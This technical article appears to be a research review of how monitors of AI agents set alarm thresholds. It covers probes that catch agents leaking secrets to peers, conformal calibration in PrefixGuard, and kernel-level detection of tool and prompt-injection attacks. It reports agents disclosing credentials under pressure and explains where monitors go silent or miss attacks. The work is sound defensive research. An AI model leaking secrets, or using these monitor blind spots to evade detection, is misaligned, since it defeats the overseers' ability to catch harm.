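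A simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same calls reached 0.96 on the test sessions, so most of the probe's success comes from labelled examples and little from access to activations. The probe also flags disclosures that the operator allows. In new sessions where a rule permitted sharing and a peer asked at once, 35 of the 36 disclosures made immediately after the target read the file crossed the threshold. A company whose agents legitimately pass credentials to each other would therefore get more false alarms than the test suggests.

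### The same probe at two thresholds

For the per-call threshold, Raghav chose the value that 5% of calls in the development control sessions exceeded. For the per-session threshold, he raised the value until about one refusing session in twenty contained a flag. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on the test sessions. It also includes Jev, a commercial monitor that reads the conversation and was not trained on this task. At the threshold used, Jev flags slightly fewer calls in refusing sessions than the probe does. A leaking session counts as caught if any call up to and including its first leak raised a flag.

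| Detector and threshold | Leaking calls caught, of 38 | Leaking sessions caught, of 38 | Calls flagged in refusing sessions, of 1,407 | Refusing sessions flagged, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, per call | 31 | 33 | 77 | 30 |
| Probe, per session | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Jev, per call | 10 | 28 | 68 | 31 |

At the per-call threshold, the probe flagged 5.5% of the calls in refusing sessions, and 24% of all the calls it flagged were leaks. That would be tolerable for a review queue. But the probe flagged at least one call in 59% of refusing sessions, so this threshold is unsuitable for halting agents.

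The per-session threshold fixes this, but the probe then catches only 10 of the 38 leaking sessions. That 26% detection rate is rough, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test sessions and a limit of one in twenty allows halting only two of the 51 refusing sessions. Its 95% interval runs from 3% to 58%. If the operator accepted halting one refusing session in ten, the probe would catch 17 of the 38 leaking sessions. On gpt-oss-20b, a similar probe that reads the private reasoning caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and flagged 7 of 27 refusing sessions. With a threshold that flagged only one refusing session, it caught 6 of 30 leaking sessions.

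In these tests, 43% of the sessions leaked. If only 2% did and the rest were like the refusing sessions, about 3% of the sessions halted at the per-call threshold would be real leaks, compared with about 12% at the per-session threshold.

An operator also needs to set the threshold on harmless sessions that were not used to train the probe. When Raghav set the per-session threshold on the training sessions instead, the probe flagged 29% of the refusing test sessions rather than about 5%. The probe had probably overfitted. It has thousands of inputs and partly memorises its training examples, so it scores harmless training calls lower than new harmless calls. A threshold set on the training sessions is then too low for new ones.

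### Why flags per call do not predict flags per session

The 77 flagged calls in refusing sessions fell in 30 of the 51 sessions, an average of 2.6 per flagged session. At the same per-call rate of 5.5%, the share of sessions halted could have been anywhere from 8% to 100%. The median refusing session had 23 scored calls, so all 77 flags could have fitted into four sessions of typical length, or they could have been spread over all 51.

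The control sessions had a lower flag rate per call than the refusing sessions but a slightly higher rate per session. The probe flagged 3.7% of control calls, and 12 of the 19 control sessions (63%) contained a flag. The flags were more spread out than in the refusing sessions, averaging 1.3 per flagged session. With only 19 control sessions, the difference between their 63% and the refusing sessions' 59% means nothing in itself, but halving or doubling the rate per call clearly need not halve or double the rate per session.

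The same problem affects comparisons between detectors. Among the refusing sessions, Jev flagged fewer calls than the probe but one more session. Jev caught 28 of the 38 leaking sessions, but it flagged the leaking call itself in only 10 of them. The other 18 count as caught only because Jev had flagged an earlier call. It also flagged 61% of the refusing sessions. Most of its flags probably reflect the peer's pressure, which is present in both groups.

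Some of the clustering comes from differences between tasks. In refusing sessions, the probe flagged 14.3% of calls in the scenario with an integration code and 1.9% in the one with a procurement price, so an average over all scenarios does not represent either one.

### Flags that start a review and flags that stop an agent

The per-call rate is the right guide for a review queue, because a reviewer is little affected by whether ten flagged calls come from one session or from ten. The per-session rate is the right guide for a rule that halts the agent, because the first flag stops the agent and any later flags in that session have no further effect.

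Raghav suggests using both thresholds. A lenient one would send single calls to a further check before they take effect, and a strict one would halt the agent. The further check needs information that the probe lacks. When Raghav halted a session only if the probe and a text detector flagged the same call, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking sessions, compared with 10 for the probe alone at the same limit on false alarms. The text detectors read the same input as the probe, and at strict thresholds they missed most of the leaks it found. A check on the drafted reply might do better, since the reply would contain the secret.

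Claude Code's auto mode already decides separately whether to block an action and whether to stop the agent. It stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and it ends the process if no user is present. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 classified actions on average. Three in a row would be extremely rare if mistakes were independent, but an agent can easily cause them by retrying a wrongly blocked action.

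The unit of review may also affect how careful people are. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about a whole plan, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

### From event scores to one session score

A per-session threshold does not have to rest on the single highest score. Any rule that turns a session's event scores x₁, …, xₙ into one number will do, and four are common:

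- The *maximum* is the highest event score. Putting a threshold on it is the same as applying the any-flag rule.
- The *count* is the number of events whose scores pass an event threshold.
- The *mean* is the average event score.
- The *sum of log-likelihood ratios* adds up how strongly each event favours harm. If f₁(x) is the probability of a score x in a harmful session and f₀(x) its probability in a harmless one, the session score is Σ log(f₁(xᵢ)/f₀(xᵢ)).

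If events are independent and both distributions are correct, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more harmful sessions than a threshold on the sum of log-likelihood ratios. Operators rarely know f₁, the distribution of events in harmful sessions, because most of the attacks it describes have not happened yet. The simpler rules avoid estimating it.

Counting works well when harm leaves weak traces throughout a session. Take a session of 50 independent events in which the monitor flags each event with a probability of 2% if the session is harmless and 10% if it is harmful. A single flag is poor evidence, since a harmless session has one flag on average. The number of flags follows a binomial distribution, and requiring more of them gives the following results:

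| Flags needed for an alarm | False alarms | Detection | Precision if 2% of sessions are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 26% | 97% | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | 89% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 57% | 78% |

Raising the session threshold from one flag to four removes 97% of the false alarms but loses a quarter of the detections. For sessions of equal length, counting is also the best possible way to use these flags. Each flag adds log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to the sum of log-likelihood ratios, and each unflagged event subtracts 0.085, so the sum rises and falls with the count. When lengths vary, the two rules differ, because about 19 unflagged events cancel one flag in the sum but don't change the count. In harmless sessions of 200 events, the four-flag rule would raise an alarm 57% of the time.

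### One decisive event

The leaks in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* are the opposite case, because the calls before a leak carry little evidence. Suppose a harmful session has 49 events that look exactly like harmless ones and one event that the monitor is certain to flag. The four-flag rule then catches the session only if the monitor accidentally flags at least three of the 49, which happens in only 7% of these sessions. The maximum score catches many more of them, provided the decisive event scores high enough to pass a strict threshold.

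Giving the scores a distribution makes it possible to compare the rules at the same false-alarm rate. Let harmless events follow a normal curve. For the spread-out case, shift every event in a harmful session upwards by 0.77 standard deviations, which reproduces the 2% and 10% flag rates. For the decisive case, shift one event by 5 standard deviations and leave the rest alone. With each threshold set for false alarms in 1.8% of harmless sessions, the detection rates are:

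| Session score | Harm spread over all 50 events | Harm in one event |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 20% | 95% |
| Count (four or more flags) | 75% | 7% |
| Mean | over 99.9% | 8% |

In the spread-out case, the mean performs better than the count because it also uses how high each score is. In that case, it is equivalent to the sum of log-likelihood ratios. In the decisive case, one large score adds only a fiftieth of its size to the mean, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

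The likelihood ratio also explains why the maximum works when a single event is harmful. If exactly one of the 50 events is harmful, and each is equally likely to be the one, the session's likelihood ratio is the average of the 50 individual ratios. One very large ratio mostly determines that average, so the highest score contains nearly all of the useful information.

Statisticians have studied the same choice when they combine several independent tests into one. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) starts from a 1954 result that any sensible way of combining tests is the best one against some pattern of deviations. It then works out the patterns for the standard methods. Adding normal scores, which corresponds to the mean in the table, is best when every test shifts by the same amount. Adding the logarithms of the p-values gives more weight to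 very small p-values.

They are sceptical of keeping only the smallest p-value, which corresponds to the maximum score. This method is exactly optimal only under a contrived condition, in which all the other results come from the harmless distribution but can never be more extreme than the decisive one. In one of their simulations, where every test deviated slightly, it detected almost nothing. This objection is weaker for a leak monitor, because the maximum can be close to the best available rule without being exactly optimal, and an agent could realistically cause harm in just one event out of many.

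*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) detects attacks in which an agent misuses legitimate tools by scoring each session at the 95th percentile of its step scores. This is a compromise between the mean, which can dilute a brief peak, and the maximum, which depends on one step that may be misjudged. In a session of 50 steps, the 95th percentile lies between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so the rule suits attacks that affect several steps but would miss a single leak. The number of high-scoring steps required grows with session length, reaching about 50 in a session of 1,000 steps.

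The evidence can be spread out within an event too. On gpt-oss-20b, Raghav's probe scores every token of the model's reasoning, and a call's score is its highest token score. On the development sessions, using the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.93, while averaging the token scores gave 0.98. An operator might therefore do best to average the token scores within each call and take the maximum across calls.

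All of these comparisons assume that events are independent. Suppose instead that the flags in the 50-event example always come in runs of four, with the same 2% of harmless events flagged overall. The any-flag rule's false-alarm rate falls from 64% to about 22%, while the four-flag rule's rate rises from 1.8% to about 22%. Counting loses its advantage because every run now sets off an alarm under either rule. Clustering is a practical concern for the count because the probe's flags in refusing sessions averaged 2.6 per flagged session. As with the maximum, an operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold from the session scores of held-back harmless sessions.

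The rules also differ in when they can raise an alarm. The maximum and the count can pass their thresholds mid-session, in time to stop the agent. The mean of a finished session comes too late to stop it. An operator can check a running mean or sum after every event instead, but the repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm unless the threshold accounts for them.

### Labels that exist only for whole sessions

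Some harmful sessions, unlike those described so far, contain no single event that someone could identify as harmful. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded agents' activity in the operating system. Whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network, it makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers ran 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container, and logged about 3,500 such events per session.

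To create attacks, the researchers planted malicious code in tools or malicious instructions in files, web pages, memory and user prompts. They label a session harmful only if its complete record matches a condition written for that attack. One condition requires that a program open a credentials file and later send data to the attacker's address. Agents open credentials files and send data in ordinary work, but a theft requires both events in one session. Other conditions require a minimum number of events, such as three program launches, so no single launch can be labeled harmful. Some conditions can match on one event alone, but the researchers still label only sessions.

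Launching a program is an ordinary event in both harmless and harmful sessions, and the median session of each kind launched 7 programs. The counts differed only in extreme sessions, with a 99th percentile of 63 launches for harmless sessions and 23,453 for harmful ones.

A monitor that judges each event alone does badly on this kind of data. King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source tool that raises an alert when a system call matches a suspicious pattern. At least one Falco rule fired in every session, so the any-flag rule detected all the harmful sessions and raised false alarms in all the others. Falco's rules were written for servers, where starting a command shell or reading a sensitive file is unusual, but the coding agent in the test did both all the time.

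Counting how many different rules fired barely helped, with an AUROC of about 0.57, because a plain count gives every rule the same weight. A rule that fires in every session, harmless or harmful, has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so it contributes no evidence. Connections to unusual network ports occurred in 4.6% of harmless sessions and 13.4% of harmful ones, so that rule does provide some evidence.

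On types of attack absent from training, detectors that used summaries of whole sessions did far better than those that read the raw stream of events. Four neural networks that read the raw stream had average AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.58. Another network, given a short summary of each session's events, reached 0.84, and a fine-tuned Llama model with the same kind of summary reached 0.92. Part of the Llama result depends on specific addresses and file names. When the researchers masked most of these in both training and testing, the Llama model's AUROC fell to 0.76. That figure may be too pessimistic, because masking removes information that a real monitor could use.

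A session score also needs enough distinct values to allow a strict threshold. In a test on tampered tools, a Qwen model acting as judge caught 73% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. But it gave many sessions identical scores, which left few thresholds to choose from. When King and colleagues limited false alarms to 5%, it caught only 0.7% of the attacks. XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many decision trees, caught 94% at the same limit.

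When only sessions are labelled, an operator can measure the false-alarm rate per session but not per event. An alert based on thousands of system calls is also harder to review because it has no obvious starting point, whereas a reviewer of a flagged leak can start with the call that set off the alarm. King and colleagues could assign every system call to the right session, but they left tracing each call to a particular tool call as an open problem.

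## PrefixGuard: setting one false-alarm limit for a whole session

An operator who scores each session by its highest event score still has to choose a threshold. Split conformal calibration sets this threshold from the scores of past harmless sessions and limits the session false-alarm rate for any distribution of scores and any dependence between events. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a monitor that warns when an agent is about to fail its task. False-alarm rates stayed near the chosen limit, but some variants of the monitor produced so few distinct scores that they never raised an alarm.

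### Ranking a new session among harmless ones

The operator needs a finished monitor and a set of *calibration sessions*, which are harmless sessions that played no part in training it. The word "split" refers to this separation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the monitor on the m calibration sessions and record the highest event score in each.
2. Score a new session in the same way and count the calibration sessions that scored at least as high.
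3. Convert the count into a *conformal p-value*, using the formula below.
4. Raise an alarm if p is at most α, the *false-alarm budget*, which is the session false-alarm rate that the operator has decided to accept.

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration sessions and the false-alarm limit is 1%. A new session triggers an alarm if at most nine calibration sessions scored at least as high, because (1 + 9)/1,000 is 1%. The operator can apply this rule by using the tenth-highest calibration score as a fixed threshold and raising an alarm when any event's score exceeds it.

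The limit holds if a harmless new session comes from the same source as the calibration sessions. The new session is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties only make an alarm less likely, because the formula counts every tied calibration session as if it had scored higher.

The false-alarm limit still holds when events within a session are dependent, because each session contributes only its highest score. If flags cluster in harmless sessions, they also cluster in the calibration sessions, whose highest scores already reflect this. The operator does not need to estimate correlations or know in advance how many events a session will have. Checking every event as it happens adds no false alarms, because the threshold already applies to the session's highest score.

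However, the limit applies to the overall mix of sessions, not to each kind. Suppose that half of a company's harmless sessions have 20 events and half have 200, with independent scores. With a 1% limit, about 0.18% of the short sessions and 1.8% of the long ones would raise a false alarm.

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to single steps of agents in simulated households, to label each step as succeeding or failing. Because the calibration is done on steps, it limits errors per step rather than per session.

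### What the calibration sessions have to represent

The symmetry argument requires the calibration sessions and a new harmless session to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent sessions from one unchanging source meet this condition. The condition can fail if the company gives its agents a new model or new tools, or if users start asking for different work. It also fails if the operator calibrates on the monitor's training sessions, as happened with Raghav's leak probe.

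The false-alarm guarantee covers only harmless sessions, so attackers cannot break it by changing their methods. They can still lower the detection rate, which conformal calibration does not guarantee. An unnoticed attack among the calibration sessions can also lower the detection rate by raising the threshold. With 99 calibration sessions and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one high-scoring attack would set it.

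*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example of how badly calibration can fail on new data. Li used conformal calibration to make network traffic classifiers return sets of labels that would usually include the true one. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets missed the true label every time in all 12 combinations tested, even where the classifier's best guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all of the sets were empty, which would at least have alerted an operator to the problem.

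Even under exchangeability, the limit holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate with a particular set can exceed it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the real rate varies from one set to another. If scores have no ties, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k, where k is (m + 1)α rounded down.

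With 99 calibration sessions and a budget of 1%, the false-alarm rate averages 1% across operators, but about 14% of operators would have a real rate above 2%, and about 5% would have a rate above 3%. With 999 calibration sessions, only about 0.5% would exceed 2%. Smaller overruns take more calibration data to become rare. Bates and colleagues point out that a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 calibration points, and its probability under the formula is about 3%. An operator who wants high confidence in a particular threshold has to make it stricter, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) does for monitors that read a model's activations.

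### How many harmless sessions a limit needs

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(m + 1), which occurs when the new session scores above every calibration session. A false-alarm limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration sessions. With 98, the smallest p-value would be 1/99, or about 1.01%, and the monitor could never raise an alarm.

Setting a limit for each event takes far more data than setting one for the whole session. For a session of 50 events, the Bonferroni correction turns a session limit of 1% into 0.02% per event. A p-value can be that small only with at least 4,999 calibration scores.

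Using every event from 100 sessions of 50 events would give enough scores but lose the guarantee, because events from the same session resemble each other and so are not exchangeable with an event from a new session. To keep the guarantee, the operator could take one random event from each of 4,999 sessions, about 50 times as many sessions as the whole-session method needs.

### How PrefixGuard scores unfinished sessions

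PrefixGuard updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step. A language model first writes a small parser for each type of agent log. The parser converts each step into the same set of fields, such as the tool, its arguments and the result. It runs without a language model. The monitor then turns the words in each step into numbers and assigns the step to learned event types. A GRU, a small recurrent neural network, processes the event types in order and produces a risk score between 0 and 1.

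The training labels come only from the final outcome of each session. A point in a session counts as positive if the agent fails within a set number of steps, called the horizon. With a horizon of three steps, at most the last four points in a failed session are positive. All earlier points count as negative, even if the agent has already made the mistake that will cause the failure.

In the September 2026 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues used 62,227 recorded sessions from four benchmarks. The agents navigate websites in WebArena, hold conversations and call tools in τ²-Bench, write code in SkillsBench, and work at a command line in TerminalBench. Sessions average between 9 and 37 steps, depending on the benchmark. The researchers trained the monitor on about 70% of the sessions, kept about 10% each for calibration and the final test, and used the rest to choose between stages of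 training.

These benchmarks measure failure, not harm, so failed sessions stand in for harmful ones and successful sessions for harmless ones. The threshold is set by applying the same rule as above to the highest risk score from each successful calibration session. The table shows the September results for the GRU with a horizon of three steps and a false-alarm budget of 10%, averaged over three training runs. An alert counts only if it comes before the final step.

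| Benchmark | Successful calibration sessions | Average precision | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of session left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 136 | 0.836 | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 718 | 0.699 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench | 301 | 0.591 | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench | 1,111 | 0.556 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |

Average precision measures how well the monitor ranks unfinished sessions across all thresholds. The monitor scored well above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that the researchers asked to estimate the risk directly. On samples of 200 unfinished sessions, DeepSeek scored 0.450 on WebArena, 0.396 on τ²-Bench and about 0.1 on the other two benchmarks.

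WebArena has the highest average precision but the lowest detection rate, partly because average precision depends on the base rate. About 30% of the unfinished WebArena sessions are positive, compared with 7% to 9% in the other benchmarks, so even random scores would have higher average precision there. Average precision also measures how well single moments are ranked, whereas an alert depends on how a failed session's highest score compares with the highest scores of successful sessions.

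The last column of the table shows the average share of a failed session that remains when the first alert arrives, with missed sessions counted as zero. This matters because a monitor can detect nearly every failure and still be too late. In three of the benchmarks, a simple baseline that looks for unusual patterns of tool use detected every failed session with false-alarm rates below 10%, but only 4% to 8% of the session was left when its alerts came.

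Training the GRU to predict whether a session would fail at any later point gave much earlier warnings. The share of the session remaining at the warning rose to 55% on τ²-Bench and 62% on TerminalBench, while detection fell to about 88% on both. On WebArena, the share rose to 40% and detection improved to 66%. An operator who wants time to intervene may therefore do better with a long prediction horizon, even if detection is somewhat lower.

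### False alarms around the 10% budget

The September version includes 72 training runs of the GRU, three for each of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. In 41 of these runs, the false-alarm rate on the test sessions exceeded 10%. Some overruns are expected because the guarantee is an average and the test sets are finite.

All 18 runs on τ²-Bench exceeded the budget, and the average for one horizon reached 13.1%. The runs all used the same calibration and test sessions, so these failures are not independent. With 718 successful sessions in each set, chance alone would give the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. A rate of 12.3% is therefore unremarkable, and 13.1% is about two standard deviations above the budget. The split was probably somewhat unlucky, but the results do not suggest a fault in the method.

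About a third of the τ²-Bench test sessions failed, which raises precision. At the rates in the table, about 80% of alerts would be correct, compared with 14% if only 2% of sessions failed.

The WebArena figures differ greatly between versions of the paper. An earlier version used 4,427 sessions, of which only 7.9% succeeded, and its monitor had an average precision of 0.900. At the 10% budget, the monitor detected 28.7% of failed sessions, but only 0.7% before the last few steps. The September version adds sessions from two other agents, which raises the share of successes to 22.4%. The higher detection rate in September may therefore be due as much to different data as to a better monitor.

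### Tied scores and silent monitors

Huang and colleagues also converted the trained monitor into a *finite-state monitor*, which a person can inspect as a diagram. It is always in one of a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk score. Each event moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Sessions that reach the same riskiest state therefore have the same highest score.

These ties can prevent the monitor from ever raising an alarm. WebArena has 136 successful calibration sessions, so at a budget of 10%, no more than 12 of them may score above the threshold. But in every run, 15 to 62 of them reached the riskiest state. A new session that reaches this state has a p-value of at least (1 + 15)/137, or 11.7%, which is above the budget. No session can score higher, so none can raise an alarm. The GRU did not have this problem because its highest scores for these sessions were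 almost all different.

In the September version, PrefixGuard's own finite-state monitor was silent in 25 of 72 runs, all of them on WebArena or SkillsBench. For comparison, the researchers built a different finite-state model that learns its states directly from the agents' steps, with no GRU in between. It was also silent in 25 runs, but out of 48.

The comparison model worked best on τ²-Bench. With 16 states, it raised false alarms in 8.8% of successful sessions and detected 83.7% of failed ones. PrefixGuard's finite-state monitor, with about 14 states, raised false alarms in 8.7% of successful sessions there and detected 99.6% of failed ones.

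One SkillsBench session shows how avoiding false alarms can mean missing a failure. An agent spent 96 steps translating a program from Python to Scala. The GRU raised an alert at step 3. The finite-state monitor reached its riskiest state at step 83 but raised no alert, because 36 of the 301 successful calibration sessions (12%) had also reached that state.

An operator would not notice this problem from ranking measures, because the silent WebArena monitors still had average precision between 90% and 97% of the GRU's. Tied scores also explain why the language-model judge that King and colleagues tested did so badly under a strict limit.

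Giving the monitor more states can reduce the number of silent runs. On SkillsBench, the number fell from 13 to 1 when the researchers let the monitor grow from roughly a dozen states to between 80 and 167. However, a diagram of that size is harder to inspect. Another standard remedy is to break ties at random. In the Scala example, the monitor could then raise an alarm for about four in five of the sessions that reach the riskiest state and stay within the 10% limit, but two identical sessions could get different decisions.

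Ties also caused the opposite error in the original test of the comparison model. PrefixGuard raises an alarm when a score is at or above its threshold, so to exclude tied sessions, it sets the threshold at the next number above the tied score that the computer can represent. The test program compared the numbers at a lower precision, which rounded the threshold back down to the tied score, so every session with that score raised an alarm. This inflated both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate in several runs. The researchers corrected the error by repeating the comparison at higher precision.

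The error can be large because all tied sessions cross the threshold together. If 62 of 136 successful sessions share the top score, such a rounding error would turn a monitor that raises no alarms into one that raises false alarms in about 46% of successful sessions. An operator should therefore check how many distinct scores lie near the threshold and test the finished alarm rule on new harmless sessions.

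### Splitting the budget across steps

Some operators cannot calibrate on whole sessions. If different vendors supply the parts of an agent, each part may come with its own error limit and report only whether a check passed. The operator then has to divide the session's error limit among the steps, as the Bonferroni correction does.

Li studied this problem in a security agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each step returns a set of possible labels and makes an error if the set leaves out the true label. The limit therefore applies to sessions with at least one missed label, not to false alarms. An agent might escalate a case to a person whenever a set does not contain exactly one label, but Li did not measure how often that would happen.

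The arithmetic of splitting a budget is the same for both kinds of error. If the two steps fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail together with probability q, then

probability of at least one error = p₁ + p₂ − q

Dividing an error budget of 10% equally between two steps gives each step 5%. If the errors are independent, the session's error rate is 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.3, about the average in Li's tests, it is 8.3%, and if the steps always fail together, it is 5%. The rest of the budget goes unused, so the limits for each step are stricter than they need to be. In Li's tests, the true labels were all present in 92.7% of sessions on average, against a target of 90%.

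In a session with three or more steps, measuring how often pairs of steps fail together is not enough to determine the session's error rate, so an operator can't rely on it to recover all of the unused budget. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. At least one step fails in 73% of sessions in the first case and 96% in the second. Overlaps between pairs can still justify a somewhat tighter limit, but the gain may be small.

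Counting sessions with any error directly gave Li a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's, while combining separate checks of each step with their overlap gave one only 0.6% tighter on average. With too few sessions, though, the direct count gave a looser limit than Bonferroni's. Li advises operators who can see every step's score to calibrate on the highest one, as PrefixGuard does, and those who can't to fall back on splitting the false-alarm budget.

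### One threshold for a verifier's signals

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a single threshold on language models that write text without using tools. The monitor checked steps in solutions to math problems, turns in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, and tokens in single responses. After each step, turn or token, a second model called a verifier estimates how likely the output is to be correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold.

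One of their two methods uses essentially the same rule as PrefixGuard. It chooses the most sensitive threshold for which (1 + number of safe calibration outputs flagged) / (m + 1) stays within the budget. The other method adds a margin so that the limit holds with high confidence for the operator's particular calibration set. As expected, the version without the margin detected more errors.

Both methods kept false alarms within their limits and flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps. The e-valuator, a more complex monitor that accumulates evidence over the steps, caught more of the wrong solutions but flagged them much later. On the single responses, the simple thresholds had the highest detection rates. Neither approach is clearly better, but an operator who wants to stop an output early has good reason to prefer the simple threshold.

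Detection depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors with a dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model, while monitors that used Mistral's own confidence in each token caught about half. Detection was close to 100% on the single responses, where the verifier had been trained on that type of data, but stayed below 80% on the conversations, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety model. Calibration controls false alarms even when the score is weak, but it can't add the information that a weak score lacks.

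A single threshold also does not account for a step's position. For example, if a verifier tends to be less certain early in a solution, early steps will cause a disproportionate share of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest varying the threshold by step as a possible improvement.

They also show that an operator can instead limit missed detections by calibrating on unsafe outputs. The operator then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results. This calibration would be hard for rare harms, because it needs a representative set of harmful sessions, including future kinds of attack.

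### Limiting the share of false alerts in a day

Even with a 1% limit on session false alarms, the company with 10,000 sessions a day gets about 100 false alarms a day. A review team may prefer to limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of alerts that are false. The share counts as zero on days with no alerts.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the conformal p-values of all N sessions in a day from smallest to largest. For a target rate r, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most rk/N and raises alerts for the k sessions with the smallest p-values.

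If the cutoff is t, harmless sessions produce at most about tN false alerts. When k sessions pass the cutoff, the estimated share of false alerts is tN/k. The procedure uses the most lenient cutoff that keeps this share within r, so the cutoff is more lenient on days when many sessions have very small p-values. On a day with no harmful sessions, every alert is false, so the procedure raises an alert on at most a share r of such days.

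The p-values of a day's sessions are not independent, because every session is compared with the same calibration sessions. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, every new session looks more suspicious. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence as the main challenge for the method. Bates and colleagues proved that the dependence is positive in a way that allows the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to still work, provided that the harmless sessions are independent of each other. As before, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

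Other ways of combining the p-values are more prone to false positives. An operator might use Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, to test whether a day contained anything unusual. With large samples and three times as many new sessions as calibration sessions, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate would have a rate of 20.5%.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to numerical claims made by a team of agents that manages a simulated electricity grid. At each step, the procedure decides which claims about voltages, loads and planned actions to flag. On steps without injected errors, the false-alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the intended level. Errors are much more common in such a test than attacks are likely to be among a company's sessions, and this difference determines how much calibration data the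 procedure needs.

Suppose the company wants at most 10% of its alerts to be false (a false discovery rate of 10%), and eight of its 10,000 daily sessions score above every calibration session. With m calibration sessions, those eight all have a p-value of 1/(m + 1), and the procedure flags them only if this is at most 0.1 × 8/10,000, or 0.008%. The company needs at least 12,499 calibration sessions to meet that threshold. If it accepted a false discovery rate of 50%, it would need at least 2,499.

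With 999 calibration sessions and the 10% target, the procedure would raise no alerts. The smallest possible p-value would be 0.1%, and at least 100 sessions would have to reach it before any could trigger an alert. On a typical day, only about 10 harmless sessions and at most the 10 harmful ones would reach it. Running the procedure on a week of sessions would not help, because the number of harmful sessions and the total would grow by the same factor.

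More calibration data can't improve the monitor's scores, however. To raise those eight alerts, the monitor has to score eight harmful sessions above all 12,499 harmless ones. The procedure also needs the whole day's p-values before it can choose a cutoff, so it suits a daily review queue but can't stop an agent mid-session.

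## Activation monitors: how many harmless sessions a guaranteed threshold needs

Ordinary conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate on average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected, so the rate may exceed the limit for the one set the operator has. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud sets stricter thresholds that keep the rate within budget for that set with 95% confidence. These thresholds require at least 59 independent harmless sessions for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

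Gao tested such thresholds on activation probes, like Raghav's leak detector, in four settings. The monitors kept useful detection in two settings, and a third had too little data to set any threshold. In the fourth, the monitors missed nearly every attack at the 5% level and raised about twice as many false alarms as intended at the 10% level.

### What counts as one false alarm

Before choosing a threshold, an operator has to decide whether one false alarm means one flagged event, one flagged session, or one flagged task that the agent attempts several times. Gao calls the thing being counted the operational unit. A harmless unit adds at most one false alarm, however many of its events cross the threshold.

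An operator can't determine how often a monitor raises false alarms per session by testing it on more ungrouped events. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless events and each session contains ten events, the share of harmless sessions with at least one flag can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how the flags cluster. A million more ungrouped events would measure the 5% more precisely but wouldn't narrow that range. The operator has to know which events belong to the same session, and the sample size is then the number of sessions.

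The choice of unit matters most in Gao's test on AgentDojo. The benchmark, introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same simulated workplace, and each pair is one security case. Gao ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each case and treated the ten attempts as one unit. A case counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt crosses the threshold, and as caught if any attempt in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal crosses it. Cases with both kinds of attempt count toward both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

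The test uses ten sampled attempts at one task, rather than an ordinary session, to imitate a system that may retry a task. This makes it deliberately hard. The resulting rates don't apply to an agent that runs each task once, or to a system that stops at its first alarm, because that system would not make the remaining attempts.

### Deriving the threshold and the minimum sample

The operator takes m independent harmless units not used in training and records the highest score in each. The threshold is the r-th highest of these scores, and only a score above it raises an alarm. The operator chooses r so that the true false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed the budget α.

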